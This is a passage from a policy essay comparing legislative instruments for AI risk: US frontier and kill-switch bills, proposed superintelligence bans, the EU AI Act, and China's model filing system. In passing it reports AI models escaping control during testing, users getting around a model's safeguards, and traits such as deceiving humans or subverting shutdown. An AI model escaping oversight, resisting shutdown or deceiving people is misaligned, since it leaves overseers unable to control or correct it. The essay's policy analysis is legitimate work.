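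The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would license the evaluators of AI models rather than the models themselves. An evaluator must show that it is independent of the AI industry and that its methods are good enough. It can lose its licence if models it has verified turn out to be too dangerous, unless it had identified the fault and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. An evaluator therefore has a good reason to report problems, even though the developer pays it. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is close to Shavell's way of weighing precautions, but it is extremely hard to apply because nobody can measure the chance that a new model will help to kill more than 50 people.

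On November 19 Trahan issued a summary of an updated version, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The update would assign evaluators, so a developer could no longer look for one likely to approve of it, as the July text allowed. It would also let officials order developers to correct faults. Under the July text, officials could penalise a developer that broke the rules or suspend a model in an emergency, but had few other options for dealing with ordinary problems.

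The bill Lieu introduced with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, is shorter and more direct. It would generally apply to companies with at least $500 million in yearly revenue from AI systems that each took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. These companies would have to be able to stop a system, cut off its users and shut it down. After a "covered incident", the Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill* (2026) also describes milder options, such as slowing a model down or limiting access to it.

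A company that ignores a shutdown order could face a penalty of $20 million a day. A company with $500 million in annual revenue would lose a year's revenue in 25 days. One with $30 billion takes in about $82 million a day, so it could pay the penalty and keep the model running. The Attorney General could also ask a court to intervene, which such a company would find harder to ignore.

The bill defines loss of control much more broadly than California does. Its definition covers any case outside testing in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, that includes an AI office assistant that deletes a few files against instructions, and the company would have to report it within 15 days. But the definition may not cover the case that Lieu cited, because the OpenAI models escaped during an evaluation. The bill defines testing as taking place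 in a controlled environment, so officials could argue that testing ended when the models got out, but the bill would be clearer if it stated this explicitly.

In the Senate, the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating another bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that the bill would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophe, a duty of care like the one in Colorado's first AI Act. The government could also block the release of certain models judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in court. According to National Law Review, an earlier Republican proposal, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, also contained a duty of care, so the idea is not limited to one party.

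| Proposal | Main instruments | What could stop a model | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley and Blumenthal) | Audit: compulsory federal testing | Developer's refusal to take part | Introduced in September 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (Obernolte and Trahan) | Disclosure rules and audits, with licences for evaluators | Temporary order after a finding of imminent catastrophic risk | In House committees; Trahan outlined revisions in November 2026 |
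| AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 (Lieu and Moran) | Duty to be able to shut systems down; incident reports | Order after an incident | In committee as of August 2026 |
| Senate draft (Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar) | Duty of care | Power to block a release | No text published by mid-September 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act | Emergency powers | Use of those powers | Outline |

Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, and PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* give the two House bills' numbers. None of the proposals had wide enough support to pass in September, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). President Trump had called the alarm about AI a "hoax", and House Speaker Mike Johnson said companies could regulate themselves. The FRONTIER Act has also lost support among some Democrats and safety groups because it would override state laws on frontier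 models.

### Is a power to block a licence by another name?

Most of these bills let a developer release a model unless an authority objects, whereas licensing requires approval before release. The difference matters most when officials do nothing, because they lack staff or cannot tell whether a model is safe. Until they act, licensing keeps the model off the market even if it is safe, while a power to block allows it to be sold even if it is dangerous.

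The FRONTIER Act's emergency power lets the Secretary of Commerce temporarily ban the development, internal use or release of a model that the Secretary finds to present an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary must justify the order if the developer asks for a hearing. A provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90, though the Secretary can renew a final order with a fresh finding. This is not licensing, and it resembles the power to recall a faulty car more than the power to approve a drug.

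The kill switch bill is even further from licensing, because the government can act only once something has gone wrong. But it is harder on the company at that point. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, the order stays in force in the meantime, and the request fails if officials don't answer within five days. A shutdown order works only on systems the company still controls. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, other people can run copies that no order to the developer will stop.

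Hawley and Blumenthal's testing programme looks more like a licence, since it comes before release and every developer has to take part. But the bill would not stop a company from releasing a model that did badly in every test, though the results might lead Congress to act or embarrass the company into waiting. Hawley told Roll Call that he wanted to put "a little more process" around testing that the administration was already doing informally.

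The Senate draft could become licensing in practice, depending on details the negotiators had not settled. Klobuchar wants developers to work with government experts to test and verify their models. If a developer had to submit each model and wait for an answer, the power to block would work much like a licence. American merger law offers a middle course. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and wait, usually for 30 days, and may then proceed unless it intervenes. A similar rule for AI would guarantee officials time to examine a model without requiring their approval.

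The government has already blocked models without any of these bills. On June 12, 2026, it placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that the order barred only foreigners from using them, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly enough and suspended access for everyone. The government lifted the controls later that month. Export controls usually work through licences, so a decades-old trade law briefly did roughly what Altman's agency would have done.

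That episode is weak evidence about fear of losing control, because the reported trigger was misuse. Amazon researchers had found that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards and use the model to find and exploit software flaws. The episode does show that an administration opposed to new AI rules would stop a model when it saw a threat to national security. The FRONTIER Act would create a power to issue emergency orders, but it would also partly restrain the government, because those orders would become the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer might reasonably prefer a bill with deadlines and hearings to a sudden order under trade law.

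### Should disclosure come first?

Supporters of starting with disclosure argue that regulators don't yet know enough to impose stricter rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the most important requirements in OpenAI's federal blueprint, including evaluations of severe risks and outside audits, depend on methods that do not exist yet. If so, a licence issued in 2026 would certify very little. Published frameworks and incident reports could supply some of the missing knowledge, and they would add little work for developers because many already write such documents.

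Regulators may also lack people. The June executive order left testing before release voluntary. No law had established the federal centre that does much of this testing, though a House committee advanced a bill that month to do so, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. The FRONTIER Act would give most of the regulatory work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that a single line among the definitions creates the post. That official would have 180 days to write rules for safety frameworks and for an evaluation industry that hardly exists. Rep. Lori Trahan's answer is to rely on private evaluators, which her office's *Trahan-Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) calls "inherently more agile than a federal regulator".

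A third argument for disclosure is that it requires less trust in officials, because it gives them less power to abuse. A government that can block any model could use that power against a company it dislikes, or spare one it favours. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that officials at the federal testing centre had been told to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). Disclosure also lets outsiders check some of what officials and companies do.

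The objection to disclosure rules is that they do not stop a dangerous release. A company can report truthfully that its model might escape its control and still release it the next day. Publicity deters a company only if customers, investors or courts can punish it in time, and they could not if the accident were large enough. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours stronger rules, also doubts that private evaluators can fill this gap soon. The group wants the government to do the checking at first, approve any private evaluators who later take over, and always keep the authority to act.

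Disclosure may not even provide reliable information. *Congress moves at tech pace*, another LessWrong essay, argues that fewer incident reports need not mean safer models, because a developer that monitors its models carefully will find more incidents than one that doesn't, and will appear more dangerous. Reports also depend on staff willing to speak up, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill's July version gave whistleblowers no route for reporting violations.

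Officials' inability to tell in advance which models are dangerous is a stronger argument against licensing than against an emergency power to stop a model. They may still recognise an emergency when a model is attacking other companies' computers. Disclosure combined with an emergency power is therefore a sensible minimum, and the FRONTIER Act proposes something close to it. This would not be enough for a failure that becomes irreversible before anyone notices, which is what licensing is meant to prevent.

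A licence to release models would miss accidents that happen before release. OpenAI's models escaped while the company was testing them, and one was unreleased, so an authority that waited for an application to release them would have acted too late. Altman's 2023 proposal covered "any effort" above a certain scale, which could have included training, but later proposals for testing and blocking models have mostly focused on release. To prevent an accident inside a laboratory, the law has to govern what developers do there, as SB 1047 would have done by requiring them to have a working way to shut a model down before they began training it.

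## Has fear of extinction produced a ban, and which fears have?

Fear of extinction has led campaigners and some legislators to ask for a ban on the most advanced AI. Theory predicts this response from people who doubt that any test could show such a system to be safe. By early December 2026, no country was known to have passed such a ban. In response to other fears, lawmakers had banned tools that make fake nude pictures of real people, and American voters had restricted data centres in dozens of places.

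### From a pause to a prohibition

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the institute published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. If they refused, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. More than 30,000 people signed, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. No leading laboratory announced a pause, and Musk launched his own AI company that July.

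In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it. Signing was easy because the statement included no demand to stop anything. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's Sam Altman had asked the Senate for licensing, so he and the supporters of a pause stated the same fear but wanted different policies.

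The Future of Life Institute went further in October 2025 and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would have no fixed end date and would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported building it. Signatories ranged from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon, but the heads of the three companies did not sign this one.

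In September 2026, the idea of a ban reached legislatures amid a surge of warnings from inside the AI industry. According to *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026), a former Anthropic employee wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Within four weeks, legislators in Britain and the United States had introduced or announced three bans.

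| Proposal | What it would forbid | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter (March 2023) | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months |
| Extinction statement (May 2023) | Nothing | – |
| Superintelligence statement (October 2025) | Developing superintelligence | Until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it |
| Alex Sobel's bill in the UK (September 2026) | Developing, deploying or operating superintelligence | Permanently |
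| Sanders and Casar's bill in the US (September 2026) | Superintelligence, and any system with a "precursor" trait; also other advanced development | Permanently for the first two; until federal safety rules exist for the rest |
| Ro Khanna's planned bill in the US (September 2026) | "Recursive" AI, which helps to build better AI | Temporarily |

Fear of extinction is unusually explicit in these proposals. Khanna gave it as the reason for his planned bill to ban recursive AI, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026). The British bill came from ControlAI, a campaign group that warns of extinction, and Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. In January 2026, a member of the House of Lords had already asked the government to recognise superintelligence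 as an extinction threat and prevent its development in Britain, in a debate recorded by Westminster Brief.

By early December, no vote to pass or reject any of these bans had been reported. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham in support of Sobel's bill, but that the government opposed it. The bill's second reading, the first debate on its principles, was due on November 13. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law because Parliament gives them so little time. The Welsh MP Ben Lake also used a Commons debate to press for restrictions on superintelligence and an international agreement, as Mansfield (2026) had reported he would in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*.

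The nearest thing to a vote on a ban came on November 12, when the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution by 405 votes to 133. The resolution mostly concerns the use of AI in European institutions, but it also calls for an international agreement on technologies that affect global security, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026).

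### The race with China

House Speaker Mike Johnson responded to the September warnings by calling the industry's fears of AI wiping out humanity overstated. He also rejected a moratorium, "because then we will lose our edge to China", Roll Call reported. President Trump called the issue a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy", and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. The following week he told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Some Republicans were less dismissive. Senator Thom Tillis rejected the word "hoax" but wanted companies to work out their own rules before Congress wrote any of them into law.

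Johnson's argument about China depends partly on his doubt about the danger. Building a superintelligence first might give a country a large advantage if people could control it, but would give it none if nobody could. So his disagreement with Sanders over policy rests partly on a disagreement about the facts.

But the argument can also persuade people who do fear extinction. Someone who expects China to continue regardless, and who trusts American laboratories to be more careful, has a reason to oppose a pause that binds only Americans, but could still support a treaty. According to Casar, some people in the tech industry similarly object to a mandatory pause at home without an international agreement.

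Casar replied that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry". That is a fair reply to Johnson's claim that companies can regulate themselves, but it does not address China. The bill deals with China better, because it would direct the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls against superintelligence abroad. Export controls on chips can slow China without its consent, but they cannot guarantee that it stops.

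Other politicians put diplomacy first. Khanna wanted Trump and President Xi Jinping to agree on "basic inspections and safety standards" during Xi's visit to Washington that month. The British letter asked Burnham to use the UK's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an agreement. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that several members compared the risks of AI to those of nuclear weapons in a European Parliament debate in October, and that talks with both the United States and China had broad support.

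Sanders also argues that the companies had already accepted the principle of a pause. His office quotes promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or delay development if their systems outgrew their safeguards. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment in February 2026, which supports Sanders's view that such promises need a law behind them and shows how strong the pressure to keep going is.

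### Defining what nobody has built

A ban on superintelligence has to describe something that does not yet exist. The British government told the House of Lords in January that people still disagree about what superintelligence is and whether anyone can build it, according to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). A ban that applies only once a system clearly exceeds human abilities might also come too late, because by then the system might be able to resist shutdown.

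Sanders and Casar's bill would therefore also ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of six "precursor" traits. These include the ability to deceive humans, modify its own functions, help design weapons of mass destruction, or automate AI research. An opinion article in the libertarian magazine Reason, *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), objects that this would outlaw systems already in use. The sponsors' own press release said that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI".

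The objection seems correct as a reading of the text. The trait of deception is especially broad, since a model that bluffs in poker deceives humans. The sponsors have a partial answer. According to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, the new federal agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, so a company might be able to correct an existing model instead of destroying it. This is much less plausible for the ability to help with AI research. A model that is very good at mathematics and programming has that ability, and a developer could hardly remove it without ruining the model for other work.

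Reason also points out that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Developers often discover what a model can do only by testing it after training, so a company might have to prove that it took reasonable care to avoid creating an ability it did not know about. Supporters of the ban could reply that this uncertainty is useful because it would make companies stay well away from building anything prohibited. But they would then have to accept that the ban forbids much AI that is not dangerous.

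In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He thought some Republicans might support it. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, had said he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of such a process if it were fully unconstrained. Even a skinny bill would need to define recursive self-improvement, a term the existing bill uses once without defining. AI's role in building AI can range from finding a mistake in training code at an engineer's request to planning and training its own successor with nobody involved. A workable rule would probably have to specify which decisions a person must make, such as approving each new training run.

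### Checking that others have stopped

Supporters of an international ban usually want to count chips, because chips are physical objects that only a few companies can make. In November 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence for two decades, drafted such an agreement. It would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of the estimated total used to train GPT-4. Inspectors would monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s.

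These numbers are consistent. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second, and developers typically get around 40% of that in practice. Sixteen H100s would therefore perform about 6.4 × 10^15 operations per second and take about five years to reach the limit, so someone with a small group of unmonitored chips could not train a forbidden model quickly.

A government that secretly linked a hundred such groups, or 1,600 chips, could do it in about 18 days. That many chips would fit in an ordinary warehouse, so inspectors would have to know where nearly all the world's chips are. Researchers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues therefore propose restricting some AI research as well as training, but research would be much harder to detect than a building full of chips.

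These problems don't rule out verification. Countries accepted inspections of nuclear material despite similar doubts, and imperfect checks might be enough if each side mainly wanted to detect a large violation early. But an agreement would require the United States and China to let inspectors into some of their most valuable facilities, and in December 2026 Trump still opposed controls on American companies.

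### The bans and limits that did pass

Several other fears have produced bans or strict limits. The table includes autonomous weapons for comparison because governments have discussed a ban on them for more than a decade.

| Measure | Fear | Forbidden act | Victim | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local data-centre measures (November 2026) | Higher utility bills, water use and air pollution | Building data centres, or building them outside local limits | People living nearby | Local voters in the United States |
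| Take It Down Act (2025) | Sexual humiliation | Publishing intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-made ones | The person shown | US Congress and the president |
| Amendment to the EU's AI Act (2026) | Sexual humiliation and child abuse | "Nudifying" tools and making child abuse material with AI | The person shown, and children | European Parliament and member governments |
| California's SB 243 (2025) | Chatbots encouraging self-harm or sexualising children | Running a companion chatbot without certain safeguards | Users, especially children | California's legislature and governor |
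| Autonomous weapons rules (talks) | Machines killing without human judgment | Undecided | People in war zones | Governments, by consensus |

### Data centres

CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures on data centres in 10 states on November 3, 2026. Voters sided against the industry in nearly all of them, and its only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Giella instead counts 47 measures, 46 of which passed. The measures restricted construction in various ways, and not all were bans.

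Opponents mostly objected to what data centres do to the surrounding area. Sanders nevertheless called the votes "an unmistakable message" to Congress in a Senate speech calling for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. The votes are weak evidence of public support for either measure, because a voter worried about her water supply may not mind if the same company builds the same computers in another state.

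Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had proposed a federal moratorium on AI data centres earlier in the year. A national moratorium would affect AI itself much more than the local votes do, because companies could not avoid it by moving to another county.

### Sexual deepfakes

In October 2023 a boy at a Texas school used AI to make fake nude pictures of his 14-year-old classmate Elliston Berry and shared them on Snapchat. Her family struggled for months to get them removed, until Senator Ted Cruz's office intervened. Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar then sponsored the Take It Down Act. The Senate passed it unanimously, the House passed it by 409 votes to 2, and Trump signed it in May 2025. Trump later called fear of extinction a hoax, but he evidently had no objection in principle to a law against a particular use of AI.

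The act forbids knowingly publishing intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, whether real or AI-made. Websites must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The act does not ban the software that makes the images. The European Union went further and banned the tools themselves in June 2026. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal did not include this ban. Legislators added it after the scandal over Grok's sexualised images, so in this case the fear came before the ban.

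The European Parliament approved the change by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). This vote is a weaker measure of support for the ban than the American one, because the same package also postponed parts of the AI Act. Some members may have abstained because they wanted the ban but not the delay.

### Chatbots and children

Fear for children has produced a mix of instruments. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. Other families brought similar claims, including the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine, who sued OpenAI in August 2025 over his death.

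California's legislature passed two bills on companion chatbots in 2025, and Governor Newsom signed only the milder one, SB 243. The law combines disclosure, safety duties and liability. It requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If a company knows that a user is a child, it must remind the child every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human, and it must take steps to prevent sexually explicit content. People harmed by a violation can sue.

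The other bill, AB 1064, would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children if the chatbots could foreseeably encourage self-harm, violence or certain other harms. Newsom vetoed it because he thought its restrictions were so broad that they might amount to a total ban for minors. US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed such a ban that October.

In November 2025 Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters, a restriction that California's governor had refused to require. Liability seems to have helped bring this about. In May a federal judge had allowed Garcia's case to proceed and had treated the app as a product for some of her claims, which meant the company might have to pay for defects in its design. In January 2026 the company and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle with several families. Legislators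 and regulators were also putting pressure on the company, so the lawsuits may not have been decisive.

### Autonomous weapons

Governments agreed in 2013 to discuss weapons that choose and attack targets without further human decisions. The talks take place in Geneva under a convention on conventional weapons, where any country can block an agreement. On November 21, 2026, the participants agreed to start developing rules. Experts have two years to produce a text, but governments have not decided whether it will be binding, according to the Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

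Action on autonomous weapons has broad support. In December 2024 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a resolution on them by 166 votes to 3. The main obstacle to a treaty is that the countries most likely to build these weapons have the least interest in giving them up, and each has a veto in the Geneva talks. Supporters could write a treaty elsewhere without those countries, as the opponents of landmines did in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, but many other countries destroyed their stocks because of it.

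### What the successful bans have in common

The successful bans forbid narrow acts that a court or planning office can identify, such as publishing a fake nude picture or building a data centre. AB 1064 failed partly because Newsom doubted that it was narrow enough, even though the victims were real children and California could act alone.

Most of the bans also had a victim whom legislators could meet or a place that voters could see. Superintelligence has no victims yet, which makes a ban on it harder to argue for. In his speech, Sanders asked why governments act on a toy that kills children or a restaurant that makes its customers sick but not on AI, and in both of those examples somebody has already been hurt.

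A ban doesn't always require a victim, though. Britain banned human reproductive cloning in 2001, before anyone had cloned a person. In 1995, governments in the same Geneva forum banned lasers designed to blind soldiers permanently, before armies had used them widely. Both bans were narrow, and few people stood to lose much from them.

It also matters whether the body that passes the ban can remove the danger by itself. A town that rejects a data centre keeps away its noise and its demand for water, even if the next town accepts it. If Britain bans superintelligence and another country builds it, the British are in as much danger as before. For this reason, Sobel's supporters also want a treaty, but a treaty has the same problem as the talks on autonomous weapons.

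The burden a ban imposes could explain much of the same pattern. Nudifying apps have few public defenders, and a company that loses one site can usually find another. A ban on superintelligence would stop the main project of some of the richest companies in the world. Narrow bans tend to impose a smaller burden, so with so few cases it is hard to separate the effects of narrowness and low burden.

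Campaigners could use fear of extinction to push for a narrower measure than a ban on superintelligence, such as Casar's skinny bill or a moratorium on new data centres. Either would be easier to define but would leave more of the danger in place. For example, a company barred from building new data centres could still train more capable models in its existing ones.

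## Why do countries with similar fears choose different instruments?

In Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country experiment, people in Britain, Germany and the United States had the strongest preference for AI rules that put safety first, but their governments have acted very differently. Germany applies a European law that bans some uses of AI and imposes safety duties on others. The United States has no comparable federal law, and Britain relies mostly on existing regulators. Public opinion differs much less between these countries than their laws do, so most of the difference in laws probably has other causes.

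### One European law, several instruments

The EU's AI Act of 2024 comes closer than any other law to giving each fear its own instrument. It mostly classifies AI systems by use and treats general-purpose models separately. The dates in the table come from a European Parliament timeline updated in October 2026.

| Part of the Act | Main fears | Instrument | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine prohibited practices | Surveillance, manipulation, sexual abuse | Ban | February 2025; December 2026 for tools that make intimate images without consent or child abuse material |
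| High-risk systems | Bias, injury from faulty products | Audit, with outside certification for some products | December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring; August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Transparency duties | Deception by chatbots and deepfakes | Disclosure rule | August 2026; December 2026 for marking the output of older generative systems |
| General-purpose models | Misuse, loss of control | Disclosure rule and audit | August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 |

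Four of the nine prohibited practices involve people's faces or other physical traits. For example, nobody may build a face recognition database by indiscriminately copying photographs from the internet. As in San Francisco, fear of surveillance led to bans. But the ban on live face recognition by police has exceptions that work like licensing. Police may use it to look for a kidnapped child, for instance, if national law allows this and a judge or independent authority approves.

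The high-risk rules respond mainly to fears of bias and dangerous products. The maker of a program that ranks job applicants will have to check its training data for bias, document how the program works and make sure that a person can oversee it. Before selling the program, the maker will also have to audit it against the Act's requirements, but can do this itself. A surgical robot will usually need a certificate from an outside body, which is something close to licensing, because older European product law already requires one for such devices.

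In the EU, developers of general-purpose models must document them, and those whose models pose "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce that risk. A voluntary code of practice, which most leading Western developers have signed, lists loss of control as one of four such risks. Developers do not need approval before release, but the European Commission can make them withdraw a model or fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €30 billion would be €900 million. California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

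The EU's AI Act does almost nothing about job loss. It covers software that hires or supervises people, but it does not stop an employer from replacing its whole staff with software that complies. The EU could hardly have paid large benefits to people who lose their jobs anyway, because its budget is only about 1% of its members' economic output and EU tax laws need the agreement of every government. The Act is also based mainly on the EU's power to set common rules for its internal market, which suits product standards much better than benefits.

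### What the EU postponed

The rules on listed high-risk uses were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which became law in July, postponed them by 16 months and the rules on AI in regulated products by a year.

The official reasons for the delay were that many national authorities were not ready and that companies lacked the technical standards they needed to work out how to comply. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies for those standards in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament. Guha and colleagues had warned that auditors need an agreed standard, and the lack of one has now delayed Europe's main response to bias.

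The delay will last longer for some products. A company that sold a type of system before the deadline can keep selling it without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. An employer could buy an unassessed hiring program in 2028, as long as the supplier launched it by November 2027 and has not significantly changed its design since.

Other amendments now let more companies process sensitive data, such as people's race or health, when they strictly need it to detect and correct bias. Without such data, a company cannot easily check whether its software treats groups differently.

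The same regulation added the ban on "nudifying" tools, which has two parts for companies that sell AI. The first prohibits selling a system intended to make intimate images of real people without consent. The second works more like a safety standard than a ban, because a company that sells a general image generator violates it only if users can predictably make such images with it and the company has no adequate safeguards.

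In the same regulation, the EU acted against sexual abuse and postponed its response to bias. The ban affected few companies' main business and could work without finished technical standards. The missing standards were probably not the only reason for the delay, since its supporters also spoke of protecting Europe's competitiveness. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the amendments because she thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and Brussels "only bought (itself) more time".

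### One liability law survived

In 2020 the European Parliament asked for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI. In September 2022 the Commission proposed a milder measure, the AI Liability Directive. According to the European Parliament's summary, *AI liability directive*, the proposal would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. Courts could also have presumed that an AI system caused the damage unless the company showed otherwise.

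In February 2025 the European Commission announced plans to withdraw its AI liability proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. It published the formal notice that October, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025). Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the announcement followed a Paris speech in which US Vice President JD Vance criticised European AI rules, but that the proposal was already in trouble. Governments had shown little interest in it, and some people doubted it was needed alongside new product liability rules, according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*.

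Those product liability rules became law in 2024 as the revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from December 9, 2026. It makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were careful, and it now counts software as a product. It was easier to pass because it updated a 1985 directive whose main principle governments had long accepted. The AI Liability Directive would have reached further into national negligence law, where legal traditions differ.

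The surviving EU directive strengthens liability for injury, damage to private property and loss of data, but it doesn't cover purely financial loss or discrimination. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable if the agent injures someone, but the directive doesn't make it repay money the agent loses. If biased software refused a woman a loan, she would have to rely on other laws, without the help in obtaining evidence that the withdrawn proposal would have provided.

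Incidents involving AI agents have since revived the debate over liability. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for liability rules, including for harm that occurs during testing. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that centrist parties in the European Parliament disagree about bringing them back. In Washington, an escape during testing had led legislators to promote a kill switch and reporting rules. The EU already had reporting rules for the largest models, and supporters of liability rules could revive an abandoned proposal. As Kingdon would expect, similar scares drew attention to whatever proposals were available in each place.

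### China's filing system

China has the closest thing to a licensing system for AI models of any large economy. Its officials created it more out of fear of losing control of information than out of fear that AI would escape human control.

The system began with recommendation algorithms, which choose the videos, news or products that an app shows. Since March 2022, a disclosure rule has required companies whose algorithms could influence public opinion or mobilise people to file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China within ten working days of starting the service. The same regulation requires companies to promote "mainstream" values, bans algorithms that make users addicted, and requires delivery platforms to protect their workers' pay and rest. The protections for delivery workers followed a 2020 magazine investigation that caused public anger about how algorithms pushed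 riders to hurry, so public concern can influence regulation in China too.

Rules on generative AI followed in August 2023. They require content to reflect "Core Socialist Values" and not to disrupt the economic or social order (Al-Maamari, 2025, *Between Innovation and Oversight*). A company that offers a chatbot able to influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file the model with officials. In practice, the company waits for them to accept the filing before it launches, so the filing works like a licence.

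The assessment has pass marks, unlike New York's hiring audit. Under technical guidance from 2024, a company must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. It must test its model on at least 1,000 of them, chosen at random, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of forbidden questions, and answer at least 95% of a set it has no reason to refuse, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse everything. This shows that a state can run something like a licensing system when it knows what it wants to test. But officials can judge whether an answer about politics is acceptable much more easily than whether a model would resist shutdown.

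Since September 2025, China has also required labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Some labels must be visible, while others are stored in the file's metadata. The EU's marking rules are fairly similar, although the Chinese government is more concerned with rumours and social order, and the EU with deception and trust. The rules are probably similar because labels are cheap and useful for both purposes.

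### Three lighter approaches

Britain had no general AI law when MPs debated compulsory testing in May 2026. Regulators supervise AI within their own sectors, such as the financial regulator in banking and the medicines regulator in medical devices. *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks* (Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this approach with a House of Lords bill that would have created a central AI authority and binding duties. The government did not have to support the bill, and it preferred flexible principles.

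South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It requires companies to label generative AI, manage the risks of "high-impact" uses such as hiring and credit, and assess the safety of very large models. It resembles the European law, but it bans no practices and its maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Much of the Act is about supporting the industry, including with data centres and training data.

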